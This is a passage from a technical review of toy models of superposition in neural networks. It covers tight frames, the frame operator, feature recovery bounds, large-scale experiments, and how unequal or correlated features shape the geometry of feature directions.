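| Shape | $n$ | $d$ | Welch bound | Largest absolute overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
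| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.612 | 0.809 |
| Turned cube (antiprism) | 8 | 3 | 0.488 | 0.805 |

All five shapes are tight frames, but only the simplices are equiangular. No set of five vectors in the plane or eight in space can be equiangular, because $d$-dimensional space contains at most $d(d+1)/2$ equiangular lines, which is three in the plane and six in space.

Elhage and colleagues explain the simplex differently. A network that represents $n$ features in $n-1$ dimensions loses one direction of the input. If it loses $(1,1,\dots,1)$, the direction in which all features increase together, the feature directions form a simplex. Losing this direction does the least harm because sparse features are rarely all active at once. In the colour example, the lost direction runs from black to white.

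The Welch bound treats positive and negative overlaps alike, so it cannot always explain which shape a network learns. For six features in three dimensions, the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron reach the bound, with every overlap at $\pm 0.447$. The corners of an octahedron form three opposite pairs, so its coherence is 1, the worst possible value. But the octahedron has no positive overlaps, while any choice of directions along the six icosahedral lines has some. The ReLU network does better with the octahedron when one feature is active at a time.

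### Capacity and the frame operator

The matrix $F=WW^\top$ is the frame operator, and Ivanov and colleagues build a theory of the toy models on it. Unlike the Gram matrix, it does not change when someone lists the features in a different order. Multiplying a feature direction by $F$ gives

$$FW_i=\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)\,W_j ,$$

which amounts to writing feature $i$ into the hidden layer, reading it along every feature direction, and adding up those directions in proportion to the readings.

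Rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails, the triangle and opposite pair from the previous section, make a convenient test. Rock gives a reading of 1 along its own direction, $-1/2$ along paper and scissors, and 0 along heads and tails. Since the three directions in the triangle add up to zero, the result is

$$W_{\text{rock}}-\tfrac12\big(W_{\text{paper}}+W_{\text{scissors}}\big)=\tfrac32\,W_{\text{rock}} .$$

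Heads gives 1 along heads and $-1$ along tails, which adds up to $2\,W_{\text{heads}}$. The whole matrix is

$$F=\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac32&0&0\\0&\tfrac32&0\\0&0&2\end{bmatrix}.$$

$F$ stretches every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector on the pair's axis by 2. These factors are its eigenvalues, and the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces. For unit columns like these, the feature dimensionality is one divided by the eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the dimension of its eigenspace gives the number of features there, $3/2\times 2=3$ for the triangle and $2\times1=2$ for the pair.

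In the example, each feature lies in one eigenspace. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this always happens when the network uses up its capacity. In terms of $F$, the dimensionality of feature $i$ is $D_i=\|W_i\|^4/q_i$, where $q_i=W_i^\top F W_i$. Let $F^+$ be the inverse of $F$ on the space that the columns span, and let $c_i=W_i^\top F^+W_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|W_i\|^4\le q_i\,c_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_i\le c_i .$$

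The limits $c_i$ add up to the rank of $W$, the number of dimensions that its columns span. Therefore

$$\sum_i D_i\le \mathrm{rank}(W)\le m .$$

The feature dimensionalities therefore add up to at most $m$. If they add up to exactly $m$, every individual inequality must be an equality, which requires $FW_i=\lambda W_i$ for some number $\lambda$. Each feature then lies in a single eigenspace, and the features within each eigenspace form a tight frame.

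Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes to identify the shape of each frame. An association scheme sorts pairs of points into a few classes so that all pairs in a class have the same relation to the remaining points. In a pentagon, for example, two neighbouring corners have no neighbour in common, while two non-neighbouring corners have exactly one. The Gram matrix of a regular pentagon has one value on the diagonal, one for neighbours and one for non-neighbours. All matrices with this pattern share a set of eigenspaces, so a group of features belongs to a scheme if the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix match those of the scheme. A simplex has only one class of distinct pairs. The two eigenspaces of its Gram matrix are the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, with eigenvalue 0, and everything perpendicular to it, with eigenvalue $n/d$.

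This description of the geometries in the toy model leaves much unexplained, although Ivanov and colleagues regard it as complete. The eigenspaces need not coincide with the small shapes. For example, a network with 60 features in 30 opposite pairs has $F=2I$, so all 60 features lie in one 30-dimensional eigenspace, and the theorem does not separate the pairs.

Tight frames can also be irregular. Four directions in a plane at 0, 20, 90 and 110 degrees form one, and each has a dimensionality of 1/2, just as in two perpendicular pairs. They use all of the capacity, even though some of them are only 20 degrees apart. The cube and the turned cube also have the same frame operator, so telling such arrangements apart requires the Gram matrix.

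More seriously, $F$ does not depend on the sign of any feature direction, because $W_iW_i^\top$ is the same for $W_i$ and $-W_i$. Reversing one direction of an equilateral triangle gives directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees without changing $F$ or the dimensionalities. In the ReLU network, the reversed version causes positive interference, which the triangle does not. Full capacity therefore narrows the possible arrangements to tight frames in perpendicular subspaces, and the choice among them has to come from the ReLU.

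### What the capacity assumption costs

The theorem assumes that the network uses all of its capacity. Ivanov and colleagues checked this assumption in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities added up to approximately $m$ throughout. At high sparsity the total fell slightly short, and a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

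For small shortfalls they prove a weaker result. If the total is $1-\varepsilon$ times the rank, then features whose dimensionality is at least a fraction $\tau$ below its upper limit hold at most $\varepsilon/\tau$ of the budget. If the total is 1 percent short, for example, features at least 10 percent below their limits hold at most a tenth of the budget. Most of the capacity still belongs to features that lie nearly in one eigenspace, or in several with similar eigenvalues.

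Features in a narrow network can come close to full capacity by chance. If 1,024 unit vectors point in random directions in 16 dimensions, their dimensionalities add up to more than 98 percent of the maximum, because so many vectors cover the space almost evenly. In 512 dimensions they add up to about two thirds of the maximum, so the runs with the widest hidden layers are stronger evidence that training organises the features. Full capacity also does not imply superposition, because features at right angles to each other, each with its own dimension, reach it too.

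Ivanov and colleagues also ask why the shapes persist after they form. If the features are statistically identical and their arrangement is symmetric, the gradient of the loss with respect to the Gram matrix has the same symmetry. Training can then change the eigenvalues but does not rotate the eigenspaces. They hypothesize that the arrangement is stable under gradient descent, but the symmetry argument does not show that a network would return to it after a disturbance.

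Using capacity well doesn't require small polytopes, as a model with a different objective shows. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies this model, which approximates a weighted sum of squared features by the squared length of the hidden vector plus a constant. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, tight frames make the best use of capacity in this model too. Yet this quadratic variant favours one large block of overlapping features over several small polytopes.

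A likely reason is that the quadratic model has no ReLU to remove negative readings. If feature values are negative as often as positive, an overlap of $-0.5$ is then as harmful as one of $+0.5$, and small groups lose their advantage. For example, sixty unit vectors in 30 dimensions have the same total squared overlap whether they form 30 separate pairs or a single tight frame in which nearly every vector overlaps with every other. The total is $60^2/30=120$, counting each vector's overlap with itself. Very few tight frames divide into small perpendicular groups, so one large block is more likely unless something favors those groups.

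### Recovery without exact symmetry

The loss determines which arrangement is best, but superposition only requires that the network can recover the features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be active at once before recovery fails. In their simplified task, features are either 0 or 1, and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$ only has to be positive for the active features and zero for the rest. This is easier than the task in the 2022 experiments, which was to reproduce the values with a small squared error.

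One theorem concerns features that are active at random, each with probability $p$. The bias sets a threshold about halfway between the readings for an active and an inactive feature, so recovery fails only if the interference on some feature deviates from its average by more than one half. When many features contribute small overlaps of both signs, such deviations are rare. For $n$ unit vectors that form a tight frame in $d$ dimensions with coherence $\mu$, recovery succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the expected number of active features satisfies

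$$pn\;\le\; d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)}-\frac{\mu}{6}\right).$$

If 65,536 vectors form a tight frame in 4,096 dimensions and no overlap exceeds 1/64, the formula guarantees recovery with 99 percent probability for an average of about 20 active features. The limit on this average grows in proportion to $d/\log n$, provided the coherence is well below $1/\log n$. The theorem does not require the frame to be exactly tight or its vectors to be the corners of a symmetric shape. A stricter version of the condition also keeps the error in every output below a chosen limit.

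A stronger requirement is that recovery work for every set of up to $k$ active features. For equiangular tight frames with more than $d+1$ vectors, Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that the largest such $k$ is exactly $1/\mu$ rounded up to a whole number, then halved and rounded down. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, $\mu$ is roughly $1/\sqrt d$, so this limit grows like $\sqrt d$. A frame of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions has $\mu=1/7$, so any three active features are recoverable. In one of their examples the same kind of frame recovers six, which is possible because most sets of six are not the worst case. A simplex does better for its size because all its overlaps are negative, so any $d$ of its $d+1$ features can be active together.

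Opposite pairs do badly by this standard. When both features in a pair are active, they cancel completely, so the guarantee covers only one active feature, however many dimensions the network has. The 2022 networks nevertheless adopted this arrangement over the widest range of sparsity. Training minimised the average error, and for sparse features the worst case hardly affects the average.

Random directions also allow recovery. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fill $W$ with independent Gaussian random numbers and show that, with high probability, the network can recover any set of up to order $\sqrt{d/\log n}$ active features. This limit is only a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$ lower than the limit for equiangular frames. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, their bounds guarantee recovery of any three active features with at least 90 percent probability. The columns of such a matrix form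 no regular shape, so exact symmetry is sufficient for recovery in these models but not necessary.

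## Toy models with thousands of features

Researchers have since trained the 2022 model with thousands of features instead of 400. In these larger networks, a typical feature overlaps slightly with nearly all the others, whereas a feature in a triangle overlaps strongly with just two.

### Uniform signals and noisy overlaps

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained networks with between 128 and 8,192 features. They kept the ReLU and the biases but used separate matrices for writing features into the hidden layer and reading them out:

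$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}x+b).$$

The 2022 model ties its weights, so $W_{\text{out}}$ is the transpose of $W_{\text{in}}$, but here the two matrices are separate parameters. All features are equally important, and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The product $M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ replaces the Gram matrix, with signal on the diagonal and interference off it.

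In one network with 512 features, each active 4.5 percent of the time, the diagonal entries were 1.29 and the biases −0.18, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. The off-diagonal entries were much smaller and looked like noise around zero. Without interference, this network reconstructs a feature with the value $u$ as $1.29u-0.18$, or as zero if $u$ is below 0.14. A value of 1 becomes 1.11, and a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.47. The large diagonal entries partly offset what the negative bias subtracts from real signals.

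As the number of features grew, the diagonal entries, the biases and the total squared interference became more uniform across features. But at 128 features, the diagonal entries still varied widely in networks with rare features and few dimensions. The uniformity does not identify the arrangement because, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, either a nearly equiangular frame or random Gaussian directions would give a similar matrix.

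Cowsik and colleagues also checked whether a few large overlaps dominate the interference on any feature, using the ratio

$$\Lambda=\max_i\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}|M_{ij}|^3}{\big(\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}^2\big)^{3/2}}.$$

A feature with $k$ overlaps of equal size and no others has a ratio of $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 1 for an opposite pair, 0.71 for a triangle and 0.58 for a tetrahedron. Pentagons and turned cubes give 0.61 and 0.54. These values stay the same however many such shapes the network contains, as long as they are perpendicular to each other. Interference spread equally over 8,191 other features would give about 0.01.

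Cowsik and colleagues found that $\Lambda$ fell towards zero as the networks grew. They wanted to justify a Gaussian approximation, but the result is also strong evidence against small polytopes. $\Lambda$ is the value for the worst feature, so it would stay at 1 if even one pair of features pointed in opposite directions and was orthogonal to all the others.

### Why the exact arrangement stops mattering

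If every diagonal entry is $a$ and every bias is $b$, the output for feature $i$ is

$$x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a\,x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}x_j+b\Big).$$

With 8,192 features active 4.5 percent of the time, about 370 are active on a typical input. The interference is then a sum of hundreds of small independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to a Gaussian, or bell curve, unless a few terms dominate it. A Gaussian has only two parameters, its mean and its variance. For feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1, these are

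$$\text{mean}=\frac p2\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij},\qquad \text{variance}=\Big(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}\Big)\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}^2 .$$

Only the sum of the overlaps and the sum of their squares appear here. Two arrangements that agree on both sums have the same distribution of false readings, and therefore the same expected loss, even if different features overlap. The bias can cancel the mean, so the loss then depends only on $a$, $b$ and the variance of the interference.

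Training can set $a$ and $b$ freely, but the variance has a lower limit because $M$ passes through only $m$ dimensions. With the diagonal entries rescaled to 1, an argument similar to the one for the Welch bound gives

$$\sigma^2\ge\Big(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}{4}\Big)\Big(\frac nm-1\Big)$$

for $n$ features. The best matrices are those of tight frames, most of which have no regular shape. The earlier finding by Ivanov and colleagues that networks with 1,024 features use nearly all their capacity is compatible with this, since one large irregular tight frame uses capacity as fully as many small polytopes do.

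Cowsik and colleagues tested the argument by building weights by hand. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows. In their illustration, the table has 256 rows, one for each feature, and they kept 40 of its columns at random. Each feature has a list of 40 signs, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of the signs of features $i$ and $j$. Every diagonal entry is exactly 1. The off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.15 in size, and the sum of their squares is as small as 40 dimensions allow.

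With $a$ and $b$ fitted numerically, the hand-built weights had essentially the same loss as trained networks across a range of compression ratios. This is expected from the argument, because the two sets of weights share the three numbers that matter and differ only in which features overlap.

A plot of the hand-built matrix shows an intricate repeating pattern, like a Persian rug, which the trained matrices lack. The pattern reflects a symmetry in the 256 feature directions. Any direction can be turned into any other by flipping the signs of suitable coordinates, and the same flips leave the whole set unchanged. The directions are therefore the corners of a 40-dimensional polytope whose corners are all alike. Trained networks did just as well without this symmetry. With this many features, a symmetric polytope is one of a great many good arrangements, and its loss is little or no lower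 than that of the others.

In a similar comparison, Guo and colleagues froze the directions of 10,000 features at their random starting values and trained only a common length and a common bias. The loss followed the same trend with width as in fully trained networks. Random directions cause somewhat more interference than a tight frame, but with 1,000 dimensions the variance of that interference is only about a tenth higher.

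### Partial and full representation

In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues used tied weights and mostly 10,000 features, with an average of $E=50$ active at a time. Other runs had between 1,000 and 65,536 features. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had lengths close to zero, even though all the features were statistically identical. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. Wider networks stored more features, until every feature had a direction of nearly the same length (full representation).

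The transition comes from a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount of error that doesn't depend on the width. Storing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the width. Guo and colleagues modelled the stored features as a tight frame with Gaussian interference and found the number of stored features that minimises the loss. For large networks, the width at which it pays to store everything grows roughly as

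$$m^*\sim E\,\ln\frac nE .$$

For 50 active features among 10,000, this estimate comes to about 265 dimensions. In the experiments, networks with 350 or more dimensions represented all 10,000 features, up to 29 per dimension. Networks that represented only some of the features still represented more features than they had dimensions, so feature directions overlap in both phases.

At narrow widths, this result disagrees with Cowsik and colleagues, who say that all features become alike in all their settings. For features active 4.5 percent of the time, the estimate implies that a large network should start dropping features when there are more than about seven per dimension. The separate encoder and decoder might explain the difference, but neither paper compares tied and untied weights.

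Guo and colleagues did not search for discrete shapes in their large networks, and they rely on earlier work for the link between polytopes and small networks. Their measurements still bear on the question, because they also trained a variant in which all directions had to have the same length. The overlaps in this variant matched those of a tight frame in both average and variance, and the interference was close to Gaussian when there were many features per dimension. If the features had formed perpendicular pairs, nearly all the overlaps would have been zero, as would the interference on most inputs.

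This rules out small shapes as the general arrangement in that variant, though a few such shapes among 10,000 features could go undetected. The variant also doesn't test partial representation, because a network that must give all features the same length cannot drop any. The 2022 network with opposite pairs was a case of partial representation, storing about 60 of its 400 features.

The Gaussian description becomes less accurate when there are fewer features per dimension. Guo and colleagues found that the interference then tends towards negative values, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian of the same variance. Since the variance is already at its lower limit, training can reduce the loss further only by changing the shape of the distribution. The same tendency towards negative overlaps is much stronger in small networks, where it produces pairs and triangles.

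### Unequal frequencies and near-equiangular directions

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used tied weights and features of unequal frequency. Most runs had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, with the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They varied $\alpha$ from 0, where all features are equally common, to 2. On average, one feature was active at a time.

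In these experiments, the weight decay setting controlled superposition by changing how strongly training shrank the feature vectors. Strong decay left about as many represented features as dimensions. With a negative setting, the same term pulled the length of every vector towards 1, and nearly all features stayed represented. This method can vary superposition without changing the data, but the training rule partly imposes the strongest superposition observed.

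Under weak superposition, the loss came mainly from the features that the network dropped, so it depended on how common they were. Under strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. This held for three quite different frequency distributions in larger networks with 10,240 features.

Under strong superposition, the feature directions fell into two groups. Those for the more common features had lengths slightly above 1, and Liu and colleagues call these features strongly represented. A network with $m$ dimensions had about $m^2/2$ of them, or all the features if there were fewer than that. This gives about 50 for 10 dimensions and about 760 for 39.

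The mean squared overlap among the strongly represented features was close to the Welch bound. That alone doesn't show that the features were nearly equiangular, because any tight frame of unit vectors reaches the bound. The better evidence is that their absolute overlaps varied less than those among random directions. This held for most settings, especially when the features had similar frequencies. When the frequencies were very unequal, the overlaps could vary more than those among random directions, probably because common features took up more of the space.

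These sets were not exact equiangular tight frames, and for larger numbers of features they could not have been, because $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m(m+1)/2$ equiangular lines. Each unit vector $w$ gives a symmetric matrix $ww^\top$, and for distinct equiangular lines these matrices are linearly independent. The number of lines therefore cannot exceed the dimension of the space of symmetric $m\times m$ matrices, which is $m(m+1)/2$. The limit is 55 vectors in 10 dimensions and 780 in 39, too few for 1,000 features.

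In a nearly equiangular set in 100 dimensions, each feature has an overlap of about 0.1 in absolute value with every other feature. In a collection of small polytopes, each feature overlaps mainly with the few others in its own polytope. For example, if the features form opposite pairs that are perpendicular to each other, each feature has an overlap of −1 with its partner and 0 with all the others.

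The less common features had larger overlaps, and in some runs their mean squared overlap was close to 1. Directions that overlap this much are hard to tell apart, so a length near 1 doesn't guarantee that the network can recover the feature. The strongly represented features are therefore better evidence of superposition than the total number of features with long directions.

### Superposition without small polytopes

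These networks show that superposition can occur without small polytopes only if their features are recoverable and the small shapes are absent. The loss formula of Cowsik and colleagues gives a way to check the first condition. With ten features per dimension, each active 0.5 percent of the time, and the best $a$ and $b$, the mean squared error is about 0.0003 per feature. Always guessing a feature's average value would give 0.0017, so the network explains more than 80 percent of each feature's variance.

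The fall in $\Lambda$ is the evidence for the second condition. Together, the two conditions support the conclusion that a large toy model can have strong superposition without small polytopes. Failing to find the polytopes in a trained model is therefore weak evidence against superposition. The experiments do not test whether finding a polytope is evidence for superposition.

The Gaussian argument shows that many spread-out arrangements are equally good, but it doesn't compare them with small polytopes. The table compares the two by mean squared error per feature. The networks with pairs store two features per dimension, with unit-length directions and zero biases, and drop the rest. The values for spread-out directions come from the formula of Cowsik and colleagues.

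| Features | Opposite pairs | Spread-out directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per dimension, each active 5% of the time | 0.0004 | 0.0019 |
| 10 per dimension, each active 0.5% of the time | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |

With two features per dimension, pairs have less than a quarter of the error, because the ReLU removes the interference within a pair unless both features are active. But pairs have to leave out four fifths of the features when there are ten per dimension, which adds far more error than a little interference on all of them would.

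The ratio of features to dimensions is therefore a good candidate for what changes between small and large models, but its effect also depends on sparsity. The 2022 network had about 13 features available per dimension, yet over a wide range of sparsity it stored only two per dimension. It stored more only once the features were rare enough to make that worthwhile.

Sparsity can also refer to either the probability that each feature is active or the number of features active at once. If the probability stays fixed, a larger network has more active features. At 4.5 percent, the number rises from about 6 with 128 features to about 370 with 8,192, which makes the Gaussian approximation more accurate. Yet the networks of Liu and colleagues spread their overlaps widely with only one active feature on average. This spread apparently doesn't require many active features, although the negative weight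 decay in those runs prevented the networks from dropping features to make room for pairs.

Tied weights are a less likely explanation. All three groups found widely spread overlaps, even though Cowsik and colleagues untied the weights and the other two kept them tied. Unequal feature frequencies don't explain the change, because Cowsik and colleagues gave all features the same frequency.

Training may also play a part. *The Persian Rug* included networks with about two features per dimension, where opposite pairs would have had a lower loss, and Cowsik and colleagues report that dominant overlaps faded over the whole range of settings they studied. If that holds at this ratio too, gradient descent did not reach the better arrangement. A possible reason is that random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so no feature starts with an obvious partner.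 Starting a large network from opposite pairs would show whether training keeps them, but none of the three studies reports doing this.

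## Toy models with unequal and correlated features

Real features differ in importance and frequency, and many tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues varied these properties one at a time in networks with few enough dimensions to draw. Small differences only stretched the shapes formed by the feature vectors, but larger ones produced different shapes. Correlations influenced which features pointed in opposite directions.

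### Unequal importance

Suppose two features compete for one hidden dimension, with importances (weights in the loss) of 1 and $I$, where $I$ is at most 1. Each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and then takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. An opposite pair has an expected loss of $(1+I)p^2/6$. Keeping only the more important feature and filling in the average of the other has an expected loss of $I(p/3-p^2/4)$. The pair is therefore better when

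$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

When the two features are equally important, the limit is 57 percent. If one is a tenth as important as the other, the limit falls to 16 percent, because sharing the line also makes the more important feature harder to read accurately.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks with two features and one dimension at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The networks either dropped the extra feature, paired it with the other one, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. With three features and two dimensions, the loss from pairing two features grows with their combined importance. The best arrangement with one pair therefore gives the most important feature its own dimension and pairs the other two.

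The same pattern appeared with 20 features in five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. As the features became sparser, opposite pairs formed first among the less important ones, while the most important each still had a dimension to themselves. All the features overlapped only at high sparsity. Unequal importance doesn't distort these pairs, because the two features point in opposite directions along their own line and have no angle to adjust.

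This division does not depend on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues describe a similar division in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, where the most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and some in between can share dimensions. Sharing is optimal there only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21 percent or more than about 79 percent of the time.

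### One feature rarer than the rest

To test unequal sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, and varied the frequency of one of them. When that feature was more common, the other four directions moved away from it, and when it was rarer, they moved closer. The pentagon formed by the five directions stretched but kept its five corners. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature's column at zero.

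The change is abrupt because each shape has its own loss curve, and the two curves cross. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that only one feature is active at a time and that the pentagon stays regular. Let $q$ be the frequency of the rare feature relative to each of the others. The two pairs make an error only when the rare feature is active, so their loss is $q/3$. With the best column length and bias, the pentagon makes an error of about 0.0158 whichever feature is active, so its loss is $0.0158\,(4+q)$.

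| Relative frequency $q$ | Loss of the pentagon | Loss of two opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| 0.4 | 0.070 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.033 |

The curves cross when the rare feature is about five times rarer than the others. The lowest achievable loss follows the pentagon's curve on one side of the crossing and the pairs' curve on the other, so its slope changes suddenly there, which physicists call a first-order phase change.

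The trained networks changed shape at a smaller difference in frequency, probably because two features are sometimes active together when each is active 5 percent of the time. Being active together does more harm in a pentagon, where each feature has two others almost opposite it, at 144 degrees. Elhage and colleagues used runs that ended in the worse shape to plot each shape's loss on both sides of the point where the losses cross.

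They concluded that, at least in some cases, unequal features produce deformed versions of the uniform shapes, with jumps from one shape to another. The experiment supports this for five features in a plane, one of which differs from the rest. The feature dimensionalities in a stretched pentagon are generally no longer exactly 2/5, so a search for exact fractions could miss the shape.

### Features that occur together or exclude each other

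Elhage and colleagues created correlated sets of features by using a single random draw to decide whether the whole set is active. The values of the active features remain independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

The effect of correlation is easiest to see with two equally important features that share one dimension. The network can store them in opposite directions, $W=[1,-1]$, or merge them with $W=[1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2]$, which makes both outputs equal to the average of the two values. It can also drop one feature and output zero for it. The table gives the expected squared error when each feature is active with probability $p$ and all biases are zero.

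| How the features occur | Opposite pair | Merged | One dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | $0$ | $p/3$ | $p/3$ |
| Independently | $p^2/3$ | $p/3-p^2/4$ | $p/3$ |
| Always together | $p/3$ | $p/12$ | $p/3$ |

Representing two features in opposite directions works perfectly if they never occur together. If they always do, it is no better than dropping one of them, and merging them gives a quarter of the error. The merged column points along their principal component, the direction in which they vary most.

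But merging does not prove that two features are correlated. According to the table, merging is also better than pairing for independent features if each is active more than 57 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that Tom McGrath's exact solution of the bias-free model contains such a "confused feature" regime.

With more than one hidden dimension, a network can prevent interference between correlated features by representing them in perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on two sets of two features. Correlated features took perpendicular directions, and anticorrelated features took opposite directions. Four directions in a plane can avoid positive overlap only by forming a square, so a square suits both kinds of data, with the features placed differently on its corners.

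Three pairs of correlated features in a plane formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair side by side. Neighbours in a hexagon overlap positively, but this does little harm within a pair because neither feature is ever active without the other. Elhage and colleagues noted that six independent features would not form this hexagon, but Jain later got hexagons from independent features, so a hexagon is not reliable evidence of correlation.

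The hexagon appeared only when the features were active less than about 5 percent of the time. As they became more common, the pairs merged one after another:

| How often each feature is active | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Less than about 5% | Hexagon with no merged pairs |
| About 5–15% | One pair merged |
| About 15–20% | Two pairs merged |
| About 25–50% | All three pairs merged |
| More than about 50% | Close to principal component analysis (PCA) |

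PCA, the standard linear method, keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. Elhage and colleagues suggest that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

In a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were also nearly perpendicular to each other, although all 20 together were in superposition. If this also happens in real networks, the features active in one type of input might barely interfere with each other, even though the layer as a whole is in superposition.

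Correlations can leave a shape unchanged in three dimensions too. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on two sets of three correlated features. The networks first learned a linear solution like PCA's, then went through several distinct stages and usually ended at an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Some runs passed through an antiprism before reaching the octahedron. Independent features can form the same octahedron, so one could not infer the correlations from its shape alone.

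Correlations also make separately trained networks more alike. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers with seven classes and two hidden dimensions to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. Each class had its own direction, and they compared the angles between these directions across networks trained from different random seeds. With independent inputs, the angles varied widely. When the inputs for certain classes occurred in pairs, the directions in each pair became perpendicular, but the rest of the arrangement still varied. When the inputs followed a cycle, so that classes next to each other in the cycle were often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements.

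This comparison matches directions by class, so two regular heptagons with the classes in different orders would count as different. The angles between particular classes could therefore vary across networks even if every network had the same shape.

### Ten thousand words as features

Synthetic correlations are much simpler than those in language. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues took their correlations from real text but kept a known list of features by treating each word as a feature. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used the 10,000 most common words that remained.

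Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word appears in the text and 0 otherwise. Training used about 1.6 million inputs. The network is the tied ReLU autoencoder from 2022, with a hidden layer of 200 to 1,000 dimensions in the main examples. Because each input entry corresponds to a known word, each column of $W$ is the direction of that word.

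The reconstruction of word $i$ is

$$x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from other words. With independent features it is mostly error, but with correlated features it can contain information about whether word $i$ is present.

For example, suppose two words always appear together, and the network places both at $1/\sqrt2$ on a single line. When both are present, each word contributes $1/2$ to its own reading and $1/2$ to the other's, so both readings are exactly 1. When both are absent, both readings are 0. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and it needs neither the ReLU nor a bias.

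A network can do the same with thousands of words if their joint variation fits into $m$ dimensions. The best linear network then uses a matrix $W^\top W$ that returns every input in the data unchanged. A word's column is usually shorter than 1, so its own contribution to its reading is only $\|W_i\|^2$. The other words supply the missing amount,

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j=(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,x_i .$$

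The squared column lengths in this solution add up to $m$, whereas they add up to about the number of words if every word is stored at full length. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals are 800 and about 10,000. Weight decay penalises large squared lengths, so it favours constructive interference. Narrow hidden layers favour it too, because they have less room to keep the words apart.

Real text fits into fewer dimensions only approximately, so some misleading interference remains. A ReLU network can therefore use both mechanisms, with related words supporting each other's readings and the ReLU removing many of the remaining false readings.

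The 2022 experiments were less favourable to merging features, because two features that were active together still had independent values, and their average could not recover either value exactly. This loss does not occur with words, which are either present or absent.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues classify overlapping features by the kind of decoder needed to recover them. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder, one without a ReLU, can recover it to the required accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. Opposite pairs of independent on/off features are in non-linear superposition if the decoder is required to explain more than half of the variance, because no linear decoder can do so.

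By this definition, PCA can produce superposition when features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues used a narrower concept, in which linear networks do not exhibit superposition. The geometry also differs under the broader definition, because positive overlaps between features that occur together are beneficial.

A synthetic data set with 12 features, modelled on the months of the year, shows a change from one kind of superposition to the other. Each input starts from a random position on a circle, and features near that position are more likely to be active, so neighbouring features often occur together and opposite ones rarely do.

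Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks of different widths on these data. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network reproduced the circular pattern that the linear network found. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs instead. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction and the circle had disappeared. On data built around a figure of eight or a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks also matched at two or three dimensions and diverged at larger widths.

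With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, about four of the 12 features are active at a time. Features on opposite sides of the circle occur together in only about 0.5 percent of inputs, whereas they would do so in about 13 percent if they were independent. This fits the earlier finding that networks place mutually exclusive features in opposite directions.

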